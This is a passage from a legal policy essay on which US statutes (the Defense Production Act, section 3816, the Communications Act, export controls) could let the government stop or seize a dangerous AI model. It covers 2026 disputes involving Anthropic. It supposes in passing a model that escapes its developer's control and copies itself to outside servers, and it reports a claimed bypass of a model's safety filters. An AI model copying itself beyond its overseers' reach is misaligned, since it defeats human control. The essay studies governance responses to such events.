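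Data centers fit the wire subsection better. They receive requests and send answers over fiber-optic cables, and the Communications Act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services "incidental to" transmission. Routers and cable connections would probably qualify. Processors are less likely to, because they generate the answers rather than carry them. If the President could close only the network equipment, he could still cut a data center off from the internet. That might contain a model that had not yet spread, but he could not be sure of stopping the model from running or of obtaining its weights.

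However, the President can use the wire power only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, which brings back all the problems of the war trigger. Under Section 706, declaring a national emergency therefore gives the President power over radio facilities, which an AI company barely uses, but not over the wire facilities it depends on. To cover a domestic AI failure, Congress would need to give the wire subsection the same trigger as the radio one, and ideally say whether the wire subsection includes computing equipment. That change would also let a president disconnect any website or telephone network after declaring an emergency, so Congress would need to define the danger more tightly.

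### H.R. 7688 and the Defense Production Act

One bill would make an emergency declaration more important to American industry. The Defense Production Act now lets officials direct companies without any declared emergency. In February 2026 Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026. It would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, and add a condition to Title I, the part that covers priority orders and the allocation of goods. The government would have to be using the powers to address one of three things:

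- a national emergency that the President has declared;
- a natural disaster that the President has declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law; or
- a public health emergency that the Secretary of Health and Human Services has determined under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act.

An AI crisis could meet the first condition as soon as the President signed a proclamation, but it would be unlikely to meet the second, because the bill refers to a "natural disaster" and sabotage by software is hard to describe as natural. The Stafford Act, by contrast, covers fires, floods and explosions whatever their cause, so an explosion at a chemical plant that an AI system had sabotaged might qualify for disaster relief.

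The public health condition would depend on what the model had done. Section 319 covers disease outbreaks and bioterrorist attacks, so a pathogen built with a model's help could meet it once people fell ill. The Secretary can also act before the President, as in 2020, when the Secretary declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on January 31, six weeks before Trump declared a national emergency. A model that had only shown it could help design a pathogen would be a more doubtful case, and one that attacked banks or power stations would probably not qualify unless the damage endangered people's health. Under the bill, then, the government would have to rely on a national emergency declaration for most AI failures.

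The bill's supporters and critics also need to settle how much of Title I the new condition would cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could invoke Title I only in one of the three situations. The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) suggests a narrower condition. The bill adds it to section 101(b), which, in the U.S. Code, applies only when the President uses these powers to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Section 101(a), which contains the basic power to put government orders first, would not gain an emergency condition. It would lose the words "or appropriate", so an order would have to be "necessary" to promote national defense.

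The narrower reading follows the text more closely. On that reading, the government could require an AI developer to accept a federal contract and perform it ahead of other work even without an emergency. It would need one of the three conditions to control the general distribution of a material, such as advanced chips, in the civilian market. That control could last at most a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that national defense required it. It is less clear whether rented computing time counts as a "material." If Congress wants to require an emergency before any compulsory order to an AI company, it should write that condition into section 101(a).

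Even on the broad reading, the bill would not stop a president from directing a company in a real AI emergency. It would require a proclamation, which takes a day at most, and create a public record of who made the decision. It would restrain officials more in quieter times, if they wanted to use the Act to favor one supplier or punish another and the President was unwilling to declare an emergency for that purpose. The energy declaration suggests that some presidents would be willing to declare one.

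The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in a vote that WTFVote's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* dates to March 4. The committee formally reported the bill on April 15, which put it on the list of bills awaiting a full House vote. In June Davidson also offered the full text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The stopgap law of September 2 extended the Defense Production Act to December 11 without changing its triggers.

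As of December 5, H.R. 7688 still appears to be pending, with little time left. The American Public Power Association notes that December 11 is a week before Congress's scheduled adjournment. Any bill not enacted by the time the new Congress begins in January expires. Lawmakers could extend the Act again without the new condition, attach the condition to another bill or let the powers lapse.

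## The case for seizing only after a company refuses an order

A company cannot prevent a war or an emergency declaration, but it can decide how to respond to an order. Under a refusal trigger, the government must first place an order and may take over the plant only if the company does not fill it. An owner who wants to keep the plant can supply the goods, then sue over the order or the price.

Requiring a refused order first also means that officials must decide what they want before they seize anything. A president can declare an emergency in vague terms, but a company can only fill an order that names a product, a quantity and a deadline. If the company fills the order, the government gets the goods and doesn't need to seize the plant.

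A refusal is also easier to prove than an imminent war. Evidence of a coming war may be secret, but a company usually refuses in a letter that both sides can show a judge. The judge needs no expertise in intelligence to compare what the government ordered with what the company delivered.

### How section 3816 works

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816, applies this design without requiring a war or a declared emergency. The President must first determine that prompt delivery of certain goods is in the interest of national security, and may then place a compulsory order for them, through the head of any agency, with anyone whose plant, mine "or other facility" can produce them.

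Under the 1948 text, the President must consult the National Security Resources Board before making that determination. The board could not veto an order, but consulting it took time and gave other officials a chance to object. A 1953 reorganization abolished both the board and its function of giving this advice. Successor agencies took over other duties of the board's chairman but not this function, so a company would struggle to argue that the President must now consult one of them. The President alone therefore decides whether the first step of the trigger is met. The President also decides alone whether a facility that doesn't yet make the goods could "be readily converted" to do so, a decision that once required the board's advice too.

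The goods must be "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose functions have since passed to other agencies. A developer that sells the same model to the military, banks and schools could argue that nothing it makes is exclusively military. The government could reply that "exclusively" describes the purchase, so boots bought for soldiers qualify even if civilians wear the same ones. That reading fits the grammar better, but it would still exclude a model bought partly for civilian agencies.

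Under a rule Congress added in 1973, the government must notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses of any order requiring payments above $25 million and wait sixty days, not counting longer recesses. Either house may block the order during that time. The *Chadha* ruling probably makes the block unenforceable, but the notice and waiting requirements may well remain in force.

The government must tell the company that it is placing the order under this section. The company must then give the order whatever priority the President sets. The President may seize if the company "refuses or fails" to do any of four things:

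- give the order that priority;
- fill it by the deadline, or as soon afterwards as the President determines is possible;
- produce the kind or quality of goods ordered;
- supply them at the agreed price or, if the two sides cannot agree, at a fair price that they settle later.

Any of these failures lets the President take "immediate possession" of any of the company's facilities and have an agency run it. The section requires no court hearing first, though the government must pay rent. A company that willfully disobeys also commits a felony, and its officers can go to prison for up to three years. Seizure doesn't require willfulness, so a company that tried its best but missed the deadline could still have its plant seized.

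Congress set a narrower trigger for steel. A separate clause of section 3816 lets the President require all steel producers to set aside an equal percentage of their output for military orders. Under that clause, the President may seize a mill only if its owner "refuses", so a steelmaker that tried to comply but fell short would keep its mill.

### Adding a war condition

Section 4882, the industrial mobilization statute, requires war as well as a refusal, so a manufacturer can refuse an order under it in peacetime without risk. A company that refuses an order under section 3816 could lose its plant, even in peacetime.

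Section 4882 requires both a war, actual or imminent, and a refusal by the owner, which protects owners better than either condition would alone. A president who exaggerates the danger of war still cannot seize a plant whose owner cooperates, and a president who provokes a refusal cannot seize the plant unless war has begun or is imminent. But the AI test case assumes peacetime, so the government could not use section 4882 even against a developer that defied every request.

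### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, which publicly refused its demand. The military had been using Anthropic's Claude models on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon began asking for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

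On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts said this use of the Act would be unprecedented.

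Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon completed the paperwork on March 3. It had chosen to exclude Anthropic as a supplier rather than force it to provide its technology.

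A compulsory order would also have faced legal doubts. The Defense Production Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Writing before the deadline, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, asked whether Claude without the contractual limits was an existing product on new terms or a product that Anthropic did not sell. He thought retraining Claude to remove safeguards built into the model would look much more like making a new product.

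These doubts weaken the claim that a refusal is easy to prove. Anyone could see that Anthropic had refused, but a court might have needed months to decide whether the refusal was legal. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. A company could do the same under section 3816, and obeying would protect its plant from seizure while the court considered the case. A company that refused first and sued afterwards would risk losing the plant if the court disagreed with its reading of the law.

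Anthropic's answer would not have met the trigger in section 3816, because the company was rejecting contract terms and the Pentagon had placed no order under that section. Hegseth could have tried to place one, since the 1991 executive order lets agencies do so. Anthropic would then have found it harder to argue that it did not make what the Pentagon wanted, because the President can determine that a facility could be converted to make it.

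But Anthropic would have had other objections. It had agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov, its model for national security users, to all three branches of government, which makes it harder to show that a purchase is exclusively military. Section 3816 covers only articles and materials, but access to a model over a network is arguably a service. Anthropic's existing Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, and a single order on that scale would have required the sixty-day wait.

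### The two lawsuits

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The first statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage or subversion. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undercut the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security.

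The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on September 25, two to one, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate the company after it refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation.

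On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

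Neither court doubted that Anthropic had refused. In its April order, the appeals court called the refusal the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges disagreed over whether the refusal made the company a risk. Section 3816 avoids that dispute because the President has to show only that a company did not fill a valid order, not that it is dangerous or disloyal. A company can also learn the consequences of refusing from the section in advance, which Anthropic could not do under the supply-chain laws.

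In the same April order, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The war with Iran had begun the day after Hegseth announced the designation. A government lawyer could cite the court's phrase to argue that section 4882's war condition was met, though the judges were not interpreting that statute.

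### Orders to stop

In the AI test case, the government mainly wants a company to stop running a model, but Section 3816 covers only orders to supply goods. A developer that ignored a warning and kept its model running would not have failed to deliver goods, so the President could not seize its data center under this section.

Officials might try to stop a dangerous model by ordering the company to supply something. They could order the model weights, but the company could hand over a copy and keep running its own. They could instead order so much computing time, at the highest priority, that none was left for the model. If the company kept serving its other customers, it would have failed to give the order priority. This would work only if a court accepted computing time as an article or material, and the bill could easily pass $25 million and trigger the sixty-day wait.

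Even a successful seizure might not let the government shut down a data center. The section lets an agency operate the facility "for the production of such articles or materials as may be required", and a data center produces nothing while it is switched off. The government could argue that possession of a building includes the right to turn off its machines. The company could answer that Congress gave possession for the purpose of production, and that closing the facility defeats that purpose.

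Congress could write a statute that allowed seizure when a company refused an order to stop running a model. Refusal would be harder to prove than it is with an order to supply goods. Officials can count missing goods without entering a plant, but they would need access to the machines to know that a model was no longer running. A company might announce that it had complied while its engineers continued to use the model internally. The statute would therefore need to give officials a right of inspection and treat denying them access as refusing the order.

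### Companies that cannot comply

A company that has lost control of its model may be doing everything the government asks. If the law allowed seizure only after a refusal, the government could not take over that company's machines, however badly containment was going.

Often this would not matter, because the company's engineers know the system best and federal officials in charge of the building might only slow them down. But it would matter if the two sides disagreed about the danger. Suppose the company believes a software patch has contained the model, while officials want every server shut off. If the company answers each request promptly and proposes a slower plan, a court might struggle to call that a refusal, even though the government still would not have what it asked for.

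Section 3816 deals better than section 4882 with a company that cannot comply, because a company that "fails" also meets the trigger. The failure must still concern military goods, so the President would have to order something like a working, secure version of the model for the armed forces and wait for the company to miss the deadline. By then the order would be little more than a pretext for seizing the data center.

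The section also lets the government seize only the facilities of the company that received the order. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, or the model has copied itself to machines elsewhere, the government would need to place a separate order with each owner. Most of those owners would probably be glad to help, so few would refuse.

### Orders written to be refused

An official who wants to seize a plant can write an order that its owner will not or cannot fill. Section 3816 makes this fairly easy. The President sets the quantity and the deadline and, if the company misses the deadline, determines whether it could have delivered sooner. The section also covers failure as well as refusal, which lets the government act when a willing company cannot deliver. But this means a company cannot avoid seizure by accepting an impossible order and doing its best, as it probably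 could under section 4882.

The February dispute offers some evidence that officials will demand what they expect a company to refuse. Anthropic had defended the same two restrictions for months when Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. The Pentagon may sincerely have wanted the new terms, so this doesn't prove bad faith. More troubling, the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral views, whatever the contract allowed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have spared the company.

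If so, Anthropic never had the control over the outcome that a refusal trigger is supposed to give a company. But the ultimatum was informal, and neither supply-chain law makes compliance a defense. Section 3816 does, because the President cannot use it to seize the plant of a company that fills its order on time. The episode is therefore a better argument against threats made in a meeting than against a refusal trigger written into law by Congress.

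A threat can also work without an order. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If a company gives in at this stage, a judge has no order to examine, and the refusal, which would have been easy to prove, never happens.

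The $25 million rule gives companies some protection against absurdly large orders, which would probably cost enough to require notice to Congress and the sixty-day wait. It doesn't protect them from an absurdly short deadline on a small order. Congress could require a deadline that a competent producer could meet, though in an AI emergency the government might have good reason to allow only a few hours.

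## The case for powers that need no emergency

Officials can use a standing power at any time, once they have made the finding the statute requires. Federal regulators, for example, can ground an unsafe type of aircraft without waiting for a war, a national emergency declaration or a manufacturer's refusal. Supporters of a standing power over AI want the government to be able to treat dangerous models the same way.

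The main argument for a power that needs no emergency is that the best time to stop a dangerous model is before anyone has misused it. At that point, the only evidence may be a test showing that the model can write working cyberattacks, and few people would call that a national emergency. But once thieves have copied the weights, or the model has spread to machines its developer doesn't control, no order to the developer can undo the damage.

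A president can sign a declaration in minutes, but someone has to persuade him first. The staff who understand the test result may work several levels below the White House, and a president has political reasons to wait for stronger evidence. Agencies can often use standing powers themselves. President Obama delegated much of Title I of the Defense Production Act to department heads in 2012, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

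A declaration also causes alarm. It publicizes what the model can do, and it might lead hospitals or banks that relied on the model to stop using it overnight. If every precaution needed a declaration, presidents would declare many more emergencies, and about fifty are already in force.

These arguments are strongest for orders that officials can easily reverse, such as a short pause or a demand for test results. They are weaker for seizure, because a mistaken finding would deprive the owners of control of their company. Apart from the Dodd-Frank Act, the standing powers compared earlier let the government direct a company but not take it over.

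### What Title I of the Defense Production Act requires

The President can use both powers in section 4511(a), priority and allocation, when he deems doing so "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This standard is loose, since an action can be appropriate without being necessary. To give an order priority, he must also find the company capable of doing the work.

The definition of "national defense" makes the trigger looser still. Congress passed the Act for the Korean War and gradually widened the term to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2023) includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure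 can be "physical or cyber-based", as long as its loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, which covers accidents and man-made events as well as natural disasters.

A model that broke into power companies' computers would therefore meet the trigger, even if no foreigner was involved. The Act's codified policy findings refer to "domestic or foreign threats". A model that had only failed a safety test would less clearly meet it. But protecting infrastructure surely includes preventing damage to it, and the President need only deem an order "appropriate".

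Under the text of the U.S. Code, the president needs the scarcity finding in section 4511(b) only to control general civilian distribution, not for every use of Title I. President Trump made this finding for ventilators in 2020. The section's amendment notes support that reading. In 1953 Congress kept the Title I powers for defense production but generally ended them for the civilian market, except where shortages would cause hardship.

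The neighboring subsection on energy supplies supports the same reading. It requires the President to make a scarcity finding before he gives an order priority or controls distribution, which shows that Congress could attach the finding to both powers when it wanted to. Another subsection requires agencies to write rules for using Title I under "both emergency and nonemergency conditions", so it is hard to argue that the Act assumes an emergency.

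Officials could order a developer to put government work first without finding that anything was scarce. They would need that finding to control who across the civilian market could buy advanced chips. They might not need it to control access to a model, because access is arguably a service. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991, but section 4511(b), which requires the finding, still mentions only materials.

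Title I is easy to trigger in an AI crisis, but it is less clear whether it lets the government stop a model. The President may allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate. A government lawyer could argue that he may therefore allocate a data center's capacity on condition that it doesn't run a particular model. The company could reply that allocating a resource means sharing it out, not forbidding a use of it. In September 2026 Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested these tools against frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

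### Information requests and voluntary agreements

Officials often need to know what a model can do before they decide whether to restrict it. Under section 4555, the President may demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records, premises or property. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer or enforce the Act. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. A person who willfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year.

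The Biden administration used the Act this way in peacetime. In January 2024 it began requiring developers of major AI systems to give the government their safety test results, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement a year later, but the section of the Act it relied on remained. If the government suspects a model is dangerous, the right to inspect premises may be more useful than the right to reports, because a company could leave the worst results out of its reports.

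Section 4558 lets the government bring competing companies together to make voluntary agreements. The President must find that conditions "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. This finding is easy to make because "may" covers threats that are neither certain nor close. Companies that follow an approved agreement gain a defense against antitrust claims. Rival AI developers could need that defense if they agreed to withhold a dangerous capability or to share details of an attack.

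Trump's munitions memorandum of June 11, 2026, shows how little the finding involves. The sentence The Jerusalem Post quoted from it repeats section 4558 almost word for word. The finding therefore opened the way to agreements with manufacturers but did not by itself compel any company to do anything. The war with Iran had drained stocks of interceptor missiles, but the section would have allowed the same finding in peacetime.

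An agency that organizes such talks must normally consult the Federal Trade Commission and get the Attorney General's approval. The President can waive the consultation if an agreement is needed after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". An AI attack on the power grid could qualify, but officials acting earlier, on a dangerous test result, would still have to follow the slower procedure.

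### The sunset clause as a hidden condition

The Defense Production Act's sunset clause works as an extra condition that has nothing to do with the danger. The dates come from the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. Code and the Senate Appropriations Committee:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | Most of the Act lapsed |
| August 1991 | Congress revived it and backdated the revival to October 20, 1990 |
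| October 2025 | Most of the Act lapsed again |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Congress extended it to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to December 11, 2026 |

The first of these lapses covered the whole of the 1991 Gulf War. That January, President George H. W. Bush issued the executive order that let agencies place compulsory orders under section 3816, which has no expiry date. The timing suggests that the government needed a substitute for the lapsed powers. Congress later made the revival retroactive, but a company that received an order during a lapse could not know whether Congress would do so.

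Some parts of the Act survive a lapse. The sunset clause exempts voluntary agreements, foreign investment review, and the section that protects companies from liability for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A separate law preserves the President's power over energy supplies. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that companies must still carry out contracts and other obligations that began before the lapse. It is less clear whether the President can still request information. Section 4555 grants that power for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but the sunset clause doesn't list the section among its exceptions.

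During a lapse, officials could invite AI developers to agree on a response to an escaped model, but could not use Title I to order them to carry one out. Voluntary agreements would be of little use with a developer that disputed the danger.

These short extensions don't seem to reflect opposition to the Act. The Senate passed the September stopgap 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Act was one small item in a law that kept the whole government funded. Congress has reauthorized the Act's provisions at least 53 times since 1950, most often in standalone bills, but recent renewals have all been part of larger defense or spending laws. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031, without changing its triggers. H.R. 7688 would extend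 it to the same date but add an emergency condition.

No further extension appears to have become law by December 5, 2026, so a president facing an AI crisis on December 12 might need another statute.

A sunset clause gives Congress a regular chance to punish misuse of a loose trigger. But the power expires on a preset date regardless of how officials have used it, and that date may fall in the middle of a crisis. Congress could keep the review without that risk by letting the powers continue for a few months after the deadline if an order is already in effect.

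### Executive Order 14409 and voluntary reviews

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a system for reviewing frontier models before release. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The system is voluntary, and the order doesn't let officials approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A president can ask companies for help without any statute, so the system needs no trigger.

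Supporters of standing powers want preventive measures such as review before release. But if the review is voluntary, a company can decline it, or go through it and release the model anyway. The government then needs a separate power to stop the release, and the power it chooses determines which trigger it has to meet.

The arrangement has become less voluntary in practice. On June 26, one developer initially released new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By October, Conner (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had still not published the framework behind that system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A company deciding whether to accept the government's requests also knew what had happened to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

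### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter required a licence before the company exported or transferred its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

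The dispute began with a reported bypass of Fable's safety filters. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the bypass could give users a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

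The letter cited two provisions, according to the law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

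Neither provision requires a war, a declared emergency or a refusal. But section 4817 sets a slower procedure for choosing which technologies to control. Several departments are supposed to identify them together, with public comment. No such review of Fable or Mythos seems to have taken place before Lutnick signed the letter. The company could argue that the department used an interim control but skipped the step that justifies one.

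The military intelligence rule fits the facts better, since a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would interest Chinese or Russian spies. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record supports a finding of risk, but found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. The risk that Russian intelligence might use Fable is a much stronger reason to keep it from Russians than from a law office in Canada, unless the department can show that blocking individual countries would not work.

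Two weeks later the government eased the restriction. In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could now provide that model to some American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place, but that was temporary too. The government thus restored the version meant for defenders before the consumer product.

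By the end of June the government also faced a lawsuit from Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada. The company asked a court to cancel the letter and block its enforcement, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the department's statutory authority.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The letter required a licence only for exports, re-exports and transfers. When someone in Toronto types a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only an answer crosses the border. The government's case therefore depends on what, if anything, Anthropic exported.

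Rozenshtein points out that the weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees with access to the weights, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive a copy of the weights.

The government has a better argument about the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and cyberattack tools can be controlled items. Working attack code that a model wrote for a foreign user might therefore qualify. An answer about a recipe plainly would not, so this argument justifies blocking some answers rather than the whole model. To defend a complete ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could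 not reliably separate the two kinds of answer, and the company and the government disagreed about whether they could.

The letter appears to have gone further and treated access itself as a controlled release. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026.

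In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill suggests that the House thought the department lacked this authority, though Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt. Together with the department's own opinions, the bill gives a company a strong argument that ordinary use of a model is not an export.

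### The foreign nexus that remains

Even if the government won that argument, it could still use the power only where a foreign person was involved. The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable; they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that had checked its customers' passports could have fully obeyed the letter and kept serving everyone in the United States.

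This makes export control a poor tool for the test case. If a model escaped inside an American data center, a letter could bar the company from giving foreigners access to the model, but could not order it to switch the model off. The letter might also make containment harder. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because many of Anthropic's staff are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If the model copied itself to servers abroad, the department might call that an unlicensed export, but penalizing the developer would not bring the copies back.

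A dangerous model on general release fits somewhat better, since it would almost certainly have foreign users. Within hours, a letter could stop the company from serving them. Whether Americans also lost access would depend on how the company checked its customers, which is an arbitrary basis for public safety.

### The critics' evidence

Critics of standing powers argue that a trigger based on an official's opinion hardly limits anyone. Grabow (2026) makes one version of this argument in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He describes the Act as a war measure that has become a general tool of economic intervention, and blames administrations of both parties for using it to subsidize favored industries. The legal scholar Dan Farber starts from a different position but takes a similar view of the Act's breadth. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That,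 by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, suggests that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully. A definition of national defense that can cover missiles, baby formula and solar panels could cover almost any decision an AI company makes.

A related problem with the Anthropic letter was that nobody outside the government knew what standard the company had failed to meet. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but called the letter "standardless" and said it rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic since February, publicly celebrated the letter.

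That doesn't prove the government was punishing Anthropic, because officials may have believed that Fable's filters were unusually weak. But without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor a judge could compare Fable with its competitors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has regularly sent is-informed letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers and kept those letters private too. Secrecy causes less trouble in those cases because each letter concerns a few identified buyers, whereas the Anthropic letter affected every user of two widely used products.

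In November 2026, *The Washington Post* reported a more troubling example. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on November 12, after admitting that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Citing three people familiar with the matter, the *Post* reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening to use the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia's board take Huang back. The board reinstated him on November 23. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

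The Act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, and section 4511 excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. But an administration official told the *Post* that the government could use the Act to shift Nvidia's production to less profitable military work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. On paper, such an order could easily meet the trigger without mentioning Huang, since military production is the core of national defense.

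The report relies on anonymous sources and the Pentagon flatly denies it, so it is better evidence of what the trigger allows than of what officials did, for which it is weak. If officials had made the threat, Nvidia's board would have had to take it seriously, because the board could not have counted on a court to find that an order for military chips did not promote national defense.

### The defenders' reply

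Defenders of these powers can answer that requiring an emergency would delay an honest president but would not stop a dishonest one, who could simply sign a declaration. Trump's 2025 declaration of an energy emergency suggests that a president who wants to use a power will declare whatever emergency that power requires.

They can also point out that nobody invoked the Act against Nvidia. Trump says he personally convinced the board to bring Huang back, and a president has other ways to pressure a company that depends on export licences and government goodwill. Repealing Title I wouldn't remove those other ways. This reply has some force, but it doesn't justify giving officials another way to make threats.

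Defenders of the Anthropic letter argue that the government acted quickly on a serious warning and began to relax the restriction within two weeks. It took no property and occupied no building. Sacks presented the letter as a reluctant last resort, saying Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. If he was right about the bypass, waiting for a declaration would have left a cyberweapon available to anyone with an account. If Anthropic was right, the government shut down two products over a minor flaw. The trigger allowed the letter either way, because it required a finding of risk but no independent check of the facts.

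Even some critics accept that the department had few alternatives. Just Security suggests it may have to rely on private, one-off orders unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Mayer Brown proposes that the department identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering every model that has them. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence, and officials could still act without an emergency.

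Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a standing power of this kind a few days before the letter arrived. He argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment found "unacceptable risks", with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal answers the complaint about missing standards better than an emergency requirement would. An emergency declaration would have put the President's name on the Anthropic letter, but it would not have specified how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop it.

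## The case for a trigger written for AI incidents

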